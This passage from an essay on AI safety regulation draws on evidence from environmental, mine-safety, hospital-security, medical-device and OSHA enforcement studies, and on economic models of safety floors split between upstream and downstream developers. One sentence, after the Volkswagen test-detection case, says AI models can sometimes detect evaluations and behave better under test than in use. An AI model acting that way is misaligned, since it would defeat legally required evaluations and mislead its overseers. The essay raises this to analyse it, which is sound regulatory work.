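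Fourteen states adopted pollution-planning laws in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the United States and found that plants covered by the laws reduced their total releases of toxic chemicals by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to change their production so that it created less toxic waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the extra reduction in releases at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants.

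Changes in production, such as replacing a solvent, are better evidence of substantive compliance than the plans are, because a plant can write a plan without acting on it. However, the plants supplied the pollution figures themselves, often from estimates, and federal officials inspected only about 3% of the plants in a given year. A pound of a mild irritant also counts the same in these figures as a pound of something that causes cancer. If a plant's use of a chemical falls just below the reporting threshold, the plant can stop reporting the chemical while still releasing it.

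Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, avoided part of this problem by following nearly 6,500 plants that had to report every year from 1988 to 2003. They excluded chemicals whose reporting rules had changed. They studied a wider set of state programmes, including technical advice, grants, awards and reporting fees, and found that these reduced a plant's toxic releases by 11% to 15% on average. The fees and the penalties for not reporting affected only chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, while technical advice reduced releases only of chemicals that no formal emission standard already covered. Plants seem to have used the advice where they still had easy improvements to make, and responded to penalties where regulators might check their releases.

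Other schemes to improve environmental management had less effect. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary federal programme that about 300 metal-finishing companies joined. The companies reported less pollution, but many of their improvements came before the programme began in 1998. Another study covered manufacturers that had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. They reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than companies without such systems, but not on other measures. Several experts at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise doubted that requiring companies to plan could produce the largest improvements, which usually need expensive equipment.

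A disclosure law for mines required even less. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, to disclose serious safety violations in their financial reports. The government's mine safety agency had published the same information on its website since 2000, and the new law added no requirement to make mines safer.

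*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines owned by the 151 affected companies with mines whose owners didn't report to the SEC. After the law took effect, citations for safety violations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%.

Two findings make it less likely that citations fell because inspectors went easier on companies that now had to publish them. Lenient inspectors would probably have replaced serious citations with minor ones, which companies didn't have to disclose, but Christensen and colleagues found no increase in minor citations. Injuries also fell, although mine operators supply the injury figures and may have become more reluctant to report accidents.

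The best sign that the affected coal mines really changed how they worked is that their labour productivity fell, which raised their labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The disclosure itself should have cost little, because companies could copy the information from the agency's website. Miners were probably spending more time on precautions and less on digging coal.

Public anger after the explosion might have put more pressure on large, well-known companies even without the disclosure law. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 law that followed similar disasters but applied to every mine, and found that the two groups of mines responded to it in the same way. The groups' safety records had also followed similar trends from 2000 until the disclosure law passed. These checks make the disclosure law the most plausible cause, though they can't rule out a reaction specific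 to 2010.

These studies cover workplace injuries and toxic releases. Both are frequent enough to count, and regulators already know a good deal about how to prevent them. We can't infer from these studies whether a plan or a disclosure duty would prevent a type of disaster that has never happened.

### Whether it matters why a company acts

Many managers believe that safety work does more good when a company wants to do it. Coglianese and Nash report a study by Robert Kagan of pulp and paper mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Mills whose managers actively looked for improvements had better environmental records than those whose managers complied reluctantly or not at all. An environmental consultant at the conference had also seen management systems work better at companies that wanted them than at companies pushed into them.

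If the improvement comes from commitment, a law that makes reluctant companies copy the practices of committed ones will achieve less than hoped. But companies that volunteer for safety work are different to begin with, so comparing them with other companies can easily exaggerate the benefit of volunteering. Levine illustrates this with the federal programme that recognises unusually safe workplaces. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt a method that has no effect. Two years later, some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those firms will qualify to join. The method will then seem to have made the members safer.

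Hospital data security provides a closer test. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) followed 2,386 American healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009. It separated proactive investment, made before a security failure, from reactive investment, made in response to one. It also compared organisations under legal pressure over data security with those that weren't.

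In one version of their analysis, Kwon and Johnson estimated each organisation's security investment in money by multiplying the tools it had, such as firewalls and encryption, by typical vendor prices and the organisation's size. Without legal pressure, each unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4% lower failure rate. Reactive investment had no detectable effect. Under legal pressure, the reduction per unit of proactive investment was only about 1%. They conclude that voluntary proactive investment does more good than forced investment.

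That conclusion could easily be mistaken for evidence that the law made security worse. In the same analysis, legal pressure itself went with a much lower rate of failure. Leaving out reactive investment, which had no clear effect, the estimated rate is proportional to

e^(−0.041·P − 1.550·L + 0.032·P·L)

where P is proactive investment and L is 1 for an organisation under legal pressure and 0 for any other. The table sets the rate at 1 for an organisation with no proactive investment and no legal pressure.

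| Units of proactive investment | Failure rate without legal pressure | Failure rate with legal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Organisations under legal pressure had fewer failures than voluntary investors until proactive investment reached about 48 units, above which voluntary investors caught up. The units depend on how the study scaled prices and size, so the rows show the pattern, not typical budgets. The estimates are also imprecise. For an organisation with no proactive investment, the 95% range for the effect of legal pressure runs from 23% to 94% fewer failures.

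Companies that buy security tools because of a law may choose whatever satisfies an auditor, which would explain why each purchase stops fewer attacks. But the law may also have pushed organisations to fix obvious weaknesses first, leaving fewer attacks for additional tools to stop. In that case, the smaller benefit per purchase would be a sign that the law had worked. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also cover the tools an organisation owned but include little information about the staff who ran them.

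Corey Angst and colleagues examined that difference between owning a tool and using it in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017). They matched data on more than 5,000 American hospitals with 938 data breaches from 2005 to 2013, and used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into symbolic and substantive adopters of security technology. The symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit, non-teaching hospitals. Having more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It was more effective at hospitals that built it into their daily routines than at the symbolic adopters, although the benefits took time to appear.

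The main weakness of this study is that Angst and colleagues inferred symbolic adoption from the kind of hospital and its record of breaches, and didn't visit to see whether staff had switched the software on. A small hospital might have more breaches because it can't afford a security specialist, even if its managers are sincere about security.

A smaller survey measured security practices more directly. In *Security Practices and Regulatory Compliance in the Healthcare Industry*, Kwon and Johnson (2012) asked 204 hospitals which of 17 security practices they had adopted, and sorted the hospitals into three groups by their answers. In the weakest group, 97% had signed data protection agreements with outside companies that handled patient information, but only 20% had training programmes for those companies. Almost all hospitals in every group checked the backgrounds of new staff, but the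 share with formal staff education ranged from 97% in the strongest group to 50% in the weakest.

Hospitals evidently find it easier to sign an agreement or run a background check than to keep training people. But the weakest group was mostly small hospitals, so their poor results may be due more to a lack of money than a lack of interest. The survey recorded hospitals' own views of their compliance, not breaches, so it can't show how much the missing training mattered.

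The evidence on motive suggests that safety work done under pressure often achieves less per dollar than work a company chooses to do, but a law can still reduce harm by making indifferent companies do some of it. A regulator should compare a reluctant company's work with what it would have done without the law, which may be nothing.

### How to pass a test without being safe

Regulators can test a product, for example by measuring its emissions, instead of relying on the company's plans and policies. This should make symbolic compliance harder, because documents alone can't pass the test, but a company can still design the product to do better on the test than in ordinary use.

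Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met American limits on nitrogen oxides only when they were being tested. The limits applied during a laboratory test in which the car drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The car's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, turned the emission controls up, and turned them down again on the road. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the cars could emit more than 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving, and that the deception lasted nearly seven years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment.

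The Environmental Protection Agency had dealt with a similar case in the 1990s. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* explains that makers of heavy truck engines had to meet a limit on average emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and load. Their engines met the limit, but after a truck had been on the road for some time, its computer allegedly changed the fuel mixture to improve performance, and emissions rose.

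According to Coglianese and Nash, the trucks released more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. In 1998 the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, or about $20,000 for each of those deaths, not counting what they had to spend on cleaner engines. Volkswagen faced a $14.7 billion judgment, but by then it had been selling the cars for years.

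A company can also exploit a narrow test without cheating. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which the outer quarter of the car's front on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier. No law required carmakers to pass it, but the institute publishes its ratings and good ones help sell cars, and many carmakers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one performed as well.

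The carmakers had made drivers safer, and starting with drivers made some sense, since every car has one and the passenger seat is often empty. But a buyer who saw the top rating would reasonably have assumed it covered the whole front of the car. Engineers had known how to protect the passenger but lacked a reason to do it until the institute began publishing passenger-side ratings. Most of the midsize cars in the first round of those ratings did well.

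Banks had a further advantage, because they helped to set their own requirements. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so that it can absorb losses without failing. International rules called Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate how much capital they needed with their own models of how likely borrowers were to default. Supervisors had to approve the models. If the basic requirement on €100 million of loans is €8 million and a bank's model rates the loans 40% less risky, the bank needs only €4.8 million and can use the other €3.2 million to lend more.

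Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied loans by German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Banks moved their loans to the new model-based system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the two systems within the same bank. They found that banks systematically understated risk under the new system, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version of the paper, the models underestimated the actual default rate by half to one percentage point.

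The financial crisis began soon after the new rules took effect, and even a model built in good faith might have missed the resulting defaults. But loans covered by the models defaulted more often than loans at the same banks that weren't yet covered. The banks also charged higher interest on the covered loans, so their loan officers apparently recognised risks that didn't appear in the figures given to supervisors.

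In each of these cases the company knew in advance what the test would measure, the test covered only part of the danger, and passing was worth a lot of money. Volkswagen could sell powerful diesel cars without paying for full emission controls, a carmaker could advertise a top rating, and a bank could lend more with the same capital. Only Volkswagen needed software that detected the test. AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, and if a model behaves better during a test than in use, any evaluation required by law becomes less reliable.

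A narrow test can even make a product more dangerous. Suppose a product could cause a disaster in two ways, each with a 0.5% chance, and spending to prevent either one lowers its chance as in the spending model. A company spends $80 million on each, which reduces the total chance of disaster from 1% to about 0.45%. A new law then tests only for the first danger and requires the company to reduce its chance to about 0.1%, which costs $160 million.

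If the company finds the additional $80 million and leaves its other work alone, the total chance falls to about 0.3%. If it instead moves the $80 million it was spending on the second danger, the total chance rises to 0.6%. The company passes the test either way, so a regulator who wants to know whether the law has helped also has to find out what the company stopped doing.

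## Does a legal minimum add to safety work or replace it?

A company can cancel much of a safety law's benefit by moving money from work on one danger to work on another. A law can also lead a company to do less safety work because it expects another company to do it. Many AI products depend on at least two companies, such as a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a software company that adapts it to summarise doctors' notes. If the law requires only the software company to meet a safety standard, the developer can do less and leave the software company to make up the difference.

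In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer of Cornell Tech draws an analogy to food safety. He imagines a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on large suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own quality controls because they know every restaurant has to check the food.

### How a weak floor can lower safety

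Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) turned this worry into a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2026. In their setup, an upstream developer builds a general-purpose AI model and makes it safe to some degree. A downstream developer then adds its own safety work and sells the product. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue.

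Let u be the upstream developer's contribution to safety and d the downstream developer's, so that the finished product has a safety level of u + d. Each company pays the square of its own contribution, which means that every extra bit of safety costs more than the one before. If all the model's parameters equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are

upstream: (u + d)/2 − u²

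downstream: (u + d)/2 − d²

Without a rule, each company gains half of the revenue from any safety it adds but pays the whole cost. It stops adding safety at 0.25, where a little more would cost it as much as it would gain. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the downstream developer to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.40. The product already reaches 0.50, but the law gives the upstream developer a reason to contribute nothing. Without the law, if the upstream developer contributed nothing, the downstream developer would add only 0.25, and the upstream developer's half of the revenue would be 0.125. With the law, the downstream developer would have to add 0.40, so the upstream developer would receive 0.20 without spending anything on safety. That is more than the 0.1875 it earned before the law.

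It therefore stops contributing, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The downstream developer now does more safety work than it did before the law. Its profit drops to 0.04, but it carries on because it would otherwise earn nothing.

Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. In the example, it happens only if the floor is between 0.375 and 0.50. If the floor is below 0.375, half the revenue from a barely compliant product would be less than 0.1875, so the upstream developer keeps contributing and the rule changes nothing. A floor of 0.50 or more can't make the product less safe than it already was. At worst, the rule makes the product about a quarter less safe.

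The range of floors that backfire is narrower when the upstream developer gets less of the revenue. With a 20% share, it would contribute only 0.10 without a rule, so it would save little by stopping. Only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 would then backfire.

In this model, a legal minimum slightly below what companies already do can do harm, although a much weaker one would not. People usually assume that a minimum just below current practice is useless at worst, and a cautious legislator might well choose one because it seems to burden nobody.

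In a later version, Laufer and colleagues let both companies invest in performance as well as safety. Still assuming that costs rise with the square of the investment, they proved that if both companies would have invested in both qualities without a rule, there is always a weak legal minimum for the downstream developer that backfires. If customers paid only for performance, safety would already be zero without a rule, so a rule could not lower it. They also let the companies renegotiate their shares of the revenue after learning about the rule but before doing any work. Across 49,686 simulated cases, some rules still backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried.

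### Putting a floor under both companies

The same floor works much better when it applies to the upstream developer. If the general-purpose model has to reach 0.40, the downstream developer still adds 0.25, because its costs and rewards haven't changed, and final safety rises to 0.65. The upstream developer loses a little profit and the downstream developer gains some.

The table compares the possible rules. An upstream floor applies to the model before the downstream developer starts work, and a downstream floor applies to the finished product.

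| Floor | Upstream contributes | Downstream adds | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 downstream | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 upstream | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.2625 |
| 1.0 downstream | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 upstream and 1.0 downstream | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

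With floors of 0.5 and 1.0, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without a rule. A voluntary promise to contribute 0.50 each would not achieve this, because the downstream developer would profit from breaking it. Once the upstream developer had contributed its 0.50, the downstream developer could add only 0.25, which would raise its own profit from 0.25 to 0.3125 and cut the upstream developer's to 0.125. The upstream developer expects this, so without a rule it contributes only 0.25.

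A law that binds both companies removes the temptation. Economists call this a commitment device because it lets people make promises that others can rely on. The law is worth 0.0625 to each company in this example. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. The rivals in the earlier example wanted a rule to stop each other from taking customers by skipping safety work, whereas the companies here are partners, and each wants to be sure that the other will do its share.

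A floor of 1.0 on the downstream developer alone achieves the same level of safety, but the upstream developer then contributes just enough to keep its partner from giving up, and takes all the profit. Real companies would hesitate to enter a business on those terms. Floors of 1.0 upstream and 2.0 downstream would leave neither company any profit, and if the floors were any higher there would be no product. A regulator would need to know a good deal about both companies' costs to set the floors well.

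### A model in which the floor doesn't backfire

Tsoy also studied an upstream developer and the companies that build on its model, but found no backfiring. A legal minimum for the safety of finished products changes nothing if the downstream companies already exceed it. If they fall short, the products' safety rises to the minimum, and the upstream developer contributes at least as much to safety as before.

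Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and lack of a direct account of competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, several downstream companies compete for customers, and each negotiates a fee with the upstream developer after that developer has done its safety work. A downstream company that has to do more work to meet the legal floor will pay a lower fee, so an upstream developer that cuts back on safety loses part of what it saves. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies settle their shares before anyone does any work, so the downstream developer bears the whole burden.

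A small change to the worked example suggests that bargaining matters most to whether a floor backfires. The new version keeps the squared costs and the single downstream developer, but the two companies agree on a fixed fee after the upstream developer has done its work, splitting the remaining gain equally. The downstream developer now keeps all the extra revenue from its own safety work, so it adds 0.50 instead of 0.25. The upstream developer still adds 0.25, because a safer model earns it a higher fee. Final safety is 0.75. A floor up to that level changes neither company's behavior, so it no longer backfires, even though the downstream developer still has no competitors.

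In Tsoy's model, safety work that the law requires of the upstream developer can still replace work by downstream companies. Suppose each downstream company wants its product to have 50 units of safety work, and the upstream developer's work is worth 20. Each downstream company adds the other 30. If a law makes the upstream developer do work worth 40 units, each downstream company adds only 10, and each product's total remains 50. The legal minimum increases the total only if it is above 50, and the downstream companies then do no safety work of their own.

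Laufer and colleagues get the opposite result for an upstream floor because they assume that customers pay the same for each additional unit of safety, however safe the product already is, so the downstream developer always has the same reason to add 0.25. Tsoy assumes that additional work prevents fewer accidents once a product is fairly safe, which seems more realistic for ordinary faults such as bad advice from a travel company's chatbot. A legislator relying on Laufer and colleagues' model would avoid a weak floor on downstream companies, while one relying on Tsoy's would worry more about a weak floor on the upstream developer, which might cost money without making the finished product safer.

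Both models also treat safety as a single quantity that either company can supply, though Tsoy allows upstream work to be less useful in a particular downstream product. A company that sells software to doctors can check summaries against patients' records, but it may not be able to find a weakness in the underlying AI model. The upstream developer can look for that weakness but can't foresee every way a hospital will use its model. The case for giving both companies duties is stronger when each can do work that the other can't, whatever either economic model predicts about total safety.

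Neither model is evidence about how real companies behave. Laufer wrote in Fast Company Middle East that his model is "not a measure of any existing law", and neither paper uses data on what AI companies spend. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the floor perfectly and leaves out catastrophic risks. Researchers could test the models by tracking upstream developers' safety spending before and after a law that applied only to their customers, and comparing it with spending on models those customers didn't use.

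### What happened when medical devices got lighter review

When a government removes a safety requirement, researchers can test whether it was adding to companies' own efforts or replacing them. Safety should get worse if the requirement was adding to those efforts, but it might stay the same or even improve if companies had been doing less because of it.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied medical devices that the FDA moved to a less demanding class. A new device in Class III, the strictest, generally needs clinical evidence and the FDA's approval before sale. A Class II device usually has to show only that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, dealing with the FDA cost an average of $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

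The FDA, on its own initiative, moved twelve types of device, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II. A larger group of simpler products, such as ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers compared both groups with three sets of devices whose class didn't change at the time: devices with similar histories, devices that treated similar conditions, and devices that the FDA reclassified later. Before the changes, patenting had followed much the same trend for the reclassified devices as for the comparison devices.

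Lighter review brought in new products and companies. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings and applications to the FDA more than doubled. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, the number of new companies entering the market rose by 72%, and the prices of outpatient procedures using them fell by about a third.

Safety didn't clearly get worse. Rogers counted reports of deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening events, which rose after devices moved from Class III to Class II, but by too little to distinguish from chance. With only twelve types of device, the study could have missed a real increase. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, reports of these events fell significantly, and patents for the devices were more likely to mention safety.

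Rogers reached the same conclusions when he measured serious events as a share of all reported problems and, for the devices he could match to insurance claims, per procedure. He used these measures to allow for changes in how much doctors used the devices and how readily people reported problems.

He attributes the fall mainly to liability. In the 1990s, many companies that sold Class II devices could defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with FDA requirements. When a device moved to Class I, its manufacturer lost that defence and faced a greater legal risk. Manufacturers of devices that moved from Class III to Class II kept some protection, and the safety of those devices didn't improve.

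Two other findings support this explanation. First, the improvement was mostly at larger companies, which have more to lose in court. A small company can escape a large claim through bankruptcy, a weakness of liability that Shavell identified. Second, Rogers found no detectable change in safety after a later round of deregulation. Companies had already lost the defence by then, so their incentives to avoid lawsuits didn't change.

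The results apply to established devices that the FDA considered relatively low-risk for their class. Engineers mostly knew how these products failed, so they could prevent the failures without a regulator's review. Rogers found that reclassifying a device while companies are still discovering how it can fail can increase the risk. The most capable AI models are closer to such a device than to an established product like ventilator tubing. The study therefore offers little support for removing safety duties from the developers of these models. It does suggest that lawmakers should be careful about what a company gets in return for complying.

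### When compliance protects a company from lawsuits

In the spending model, a legal defence can lead a company to spend less on safety. Suppose a law requires $110 million of safety work, and courts don't make a company pay for a disaster if it has done that work. A company that could pay for the full $100 billion of harm would have spent $230 million because of liability alone. With the defence, it has no reason to spend more than $110 million, so the legal minimum becomes a maximum, as some spending floors have, and the company's chance of causing a disaster rises from 0.1% to 0.33%.

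The same law has the opposite effect on a company that would have borne only 10% of the harm. That company would have spent nothing, so the law reduces its chance of disaster from 1% to 0.33%.

| Company | No rule | Rule with a legal defence | Rule without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would bear all of the harm | 0.1% | 0.33% | 0.1% |
| Would bear 10% of the harm | 1% | 0.33% | 0.33% |

With one rich company and one poor one, the rule is worth having even with the defence, because it lowers the sum of the two chances from 1.1% to about 0.67%. Without the defence, the sum would be about 0.43%. If there were several rich companies for every poor one, the rule with the defence could do more harm than good.

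The law can avoid this problem by keeping companies liable even when they comply, as Amodei proposes. Companies would object that they could follow every instruction from the regulator and still lose in court. That objection is fair when the regulator has prescribed the exact method, but weaker when the law sets a minimum and the company knows about a danger that the minimum doesn't cover.

### When a rule about one harm takes money from another

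A company can also pay for new duties by neglecting an unrelated danger. A 2024 draft study found more workplace safety violations at financially constrained firms after climate rules took effect. A company that can't easily borrow has to find the money elsewhere in its budget, and managers can put off maintenance or training for a while without outsiders noticing.

This finding concerns workers' safety at companies that were short of money. It doesn't show that companies with plenty of money make the same cuts, and it isn't direct evidence about the safety of what the companies sell. Violations are also an imperfect measure of danger, because inspectors must visit a workplace to record them. If they visited some companies more often than before, they would probably have found more violations even if conditions hadn't changed.

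The likely parallel in AI is a small developer that has to meet several new duties at once. It might pay for a required report on cyber attacks by cancelling research on whether its model deceives users. The leading developers can raise more money, but they can't quickly hire many more people who know how to test a model for dangerous behaviour. If a law requires many evaluations by a fixed date, those people may have to abandon research that no law requires, including work on better evaluations.

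## What makes compliance substantive

A company that moves staff from voluntary research to legally required evaluations still has to decide how seriously to do them. In the spending model, only a fine above $1.3 billion made real safety work cheaper than paperwork. Few regulators can impose fines that large, yet many companies do real safety work anyway.

### The fine a calculating company would fear

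*Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) reports that the US federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) typically inspects less than 1% each year of the more than 8 million workplaces it oversees, and that its average fine is about $5,000.

Let C be the cost of fixing a hazard, δ what the fix saves the company (through fewer compensation claims, for example), π the chance of an inspection and F the fine. In Watson's model, an inspector who finds the hazard fines the company and also makes it fix the problem. The company therefore fixes the hazard in advance only if

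δ − C ≥ π(δ − C − F)

The left side is what the company gains or loses by acting now, and the right side is what it can expect if it waits. The smallest fine that makes it act is

F = (C − δ)·(1 − π)/π

The last fraction as written here follows from the inequality, but Watson's paper prints it upside down. Suppose the fix costs the company $10,000 and saves it $4,000, for a net loss of $6,000.

| Chance of inspection | Fine needed |
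|---|---|
| 1% | $594,000 |
| 5% | $114,000 |
| 10% | $54,000 |
| 50% | $6,000 |

At a 1% chance of inspection, the average fine of $5,000 would give a company a financial reason to fix a hazard only if the net cost of fixing it were about $50 or less. Even the maximum fine for a wilful violation in 2025, $165,514, would raise that limit to only about $1,700.

The formula implies that doubling a small chance of inspection deters violations about as well as doubling the fine. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* tested this by asking environmental managers at businesses regulated under the Clean Water Act how they would act in hypothetical situations. They responded equally to larger fines and to more likely ones. But Cohen's research on oil spills found that the frequency of Coast Guard inspections mattered more than the severity of punishment, and actual spills are better evidence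 than answers to hypothetical questions.

### Why companies comply when penalties are small

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that American firms complied with pollution rules much of the time, even though the EPA rarely pursued the violations it found and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying. This is now known as the Harrington paradox.

Firms may comply less than official records suggest. Heyes, in a review of research on enforcement, points out that an official compliance rate of 70% means only that the agency has not shown 70% of firms to be breaking the rules. With few inspections, the true rate is probably lower. Penalties can also be tougher for serious breaches. In 2001, Norway's pollution agency found minor breaches at about 80% of firms but no serious ones, and Norwegian law punished serious breaches severely.

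Harrington's own explanation was that regulators treat companies differently according to their records. Suppose complying costs a company $6,000 a year. The regulator hardly ever inspects companies with good records, but it puts any violator it catches on a watch list. Each year it inspects 20% of the companies on the list, fines violators $15,000, and removes companies that pass. A company on the list that kept violating would pay an average of $3,000 a year in fines, half the cost of complying, but it would pay that indefinitely. If it complied instead, it would wait an average of five years for an inspection, at a total cost of $30,000, and then get off the list. A company that expects to stay in business for much longer than ten years would therefore save money by complying until it got off the list.

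Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's model in a laboratory, where participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Their compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which Cason and Gangadharan attribute to people's limited ability to work out the best strategy. *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) offers another explanation, in which the agency overlooks some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. For example, an inspector might ignore a late report from a company that agrees to repair a leaking tank. The agency would then look lenient in the records even though it had gained better compliance in return.

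These explanations assume that companies comply only when it is in their interest. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) examined this assumption by surveying companies for *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*. They first chose eight cases in which the EPA had announced heavy penalties in 2000. In one, the vice-president of a Denver electroplating company received a 12-month sentence after the company kept discharging metals into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings. The 233 facilities they then surveyed were in the same states and industries as these cases.

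Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry, even after interviewers described it. But 89% could identify a penalty against another firm, and 63% said they had taken some action after hearing about such penalties. Thornton and colleagues conclude that most of these firms were already complying for other reasons. News of a penalty reminded them to check that their own procedures were working, and reassured them that competitors who broke the rules would be punished.

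That reassurance matters if companies fear losing business to less careful rivals. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply as long as the 5% got caught. His percentages were a guess, but they illustrate how punishing a few violators could keep many willing companies compliant.

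The survey relies on what compliance staff said about their own work, and people who take compliance seriously may pay more attention to news about fines. Pollution records provide some independent support. Between 1990 and 2004, American plants discharged less pollution into water during periods of strict enforcement, and most of the reduction came from plants that usually stayed well below their legal limits. Those plants had little reason to fear a fine, but they could still respond to a reminder.

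The reasons for complying also vary with the size of the company. *Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2004) draws on interviews with managers at 34 electroplating and chemical companies. The electroplaters were mostly small, with a median of 32 employees, and 90% of them considered fines and prison a powerful motive for their industry. One owner told his workers, "If we get a fine your raise is gone". Sixty percent of the electroplaters thought they had to comply or close.

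Large chemical companies worried more about their reputations. Many had changed their approach after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Most of the companies that worried about their reputations did substantially more than the law required, partly to manage risk and partly so that the public would continue to tolerate them. Almost half of all the managers also gave moral reasons for complying.

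Reputation has less influence over companies that few people have heard of, such as trucking companies. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) examines the limits of reputational pressure in that industry. The leading AI developers are more like the large chemical companies, since journalists and politicians watch them closely, but their reputations depend only on what outsiders can see.

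### Whether larger fines work better

Watson studied what happened to plants after their first surprise inspection, using OSHA records from 2000 to 2015 linked to confidential census data. For the main comparison, Watson matched 3,600 fined plants with 3,600 similar plants that inspectors had visited but not fined.

Plants fined less than $100 per worker had up to 5% higher employment than unfined plants for a few years. About 1% of plants close in a typical year, and these plants' chance of closing was about half a percentage point lower than that of unfined plants. Plants with higher fines lost jobs for a while, and their chance of closing rose by about 70%.

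The contrast is less clear when Watson averages over the whole period after the inspection. Neither effect on employment is statistically significant, nor is the increase in closures after high fines. The fall in closures after low fines is significant only at the 10% level.

Watson suggests that OSHA tends to charge small fines for hazards that are cheap to fix. To protect construction workers from lead, a company may only need to launder their clothes, and the average fine for lead violations is $12 per worker. Protecting them from the solvent methylene chloride requires expensive air filtration and monitoring, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. Managers may overlook a cheap fix that would save money until an inspector requires it, as the Massachusetts firms did with toxic chemicals.

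That explanation is plausible, but Watson estimated direct costs from the wording of more than 200 rules, and those with higher fines appeared slightly cheaper to follow. Watson argues that lost productivity and damaged reputations make up the difference. Plants with high fines did pay new workers about 4.4% more, which might mean that people were reluctant to work there. Serious violations may also be a sign of bad management, and a badly managed plant is more likely to close regardless of its fines. Watson matched plants on characteristics such as age, size and pay, but not on how dangerous they were.

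The study has no data on injuries. Watson assumes, from earlier research, that fined plants became safer and that plants with high fines improved most. The results therefore weaken the claim that enforcement always harms businesses, but they can't show that a larger fine makes a company do more safety work, or that the work is any good.

Fan, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety*, studied how companies behaved after a violation, using data on 2,965 publicly listed American manufacturers and 4,474 OSHA violation records. Companies with more past violations were less likely to break the same clause again, but they broke other clauses more often and had more violations in total.

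For example, a company cited for having no procedure for storing hazardous materials might write one but not train the people who handle the materials. Writing and following the procedure would be substantive compliance with that clause, but the company would have learned little about running a safe plant. Companies did better where penalties were stricter, and where they had certified their safety management under a voluntary standard, OHSAS 18001.

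These are correlations, and they have other possible explanations. A careless company tends to break many rules, both before and after a citation. Inspectors may also return more often to past violators and find more as a result. Companies that seek certification probably cared more about safety to begin with. The narrow finding about repeated violations may be the most useful, since it suggests that companies fix what inspectors write down. If an AI regulator cited a developer for skipping one evaluation, the developer might add that evaluation and leave the rest of its testing as it was.

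### Checking whether companies keep their promises

Many safety rules rely on companies to police themselves, and so do the safety frameworks that AI developers publish. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when commitments to self-policing lead to better practice. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. An EPA policy allowed lower penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations, and some facilities used the policy to commit themselves to self-policing.

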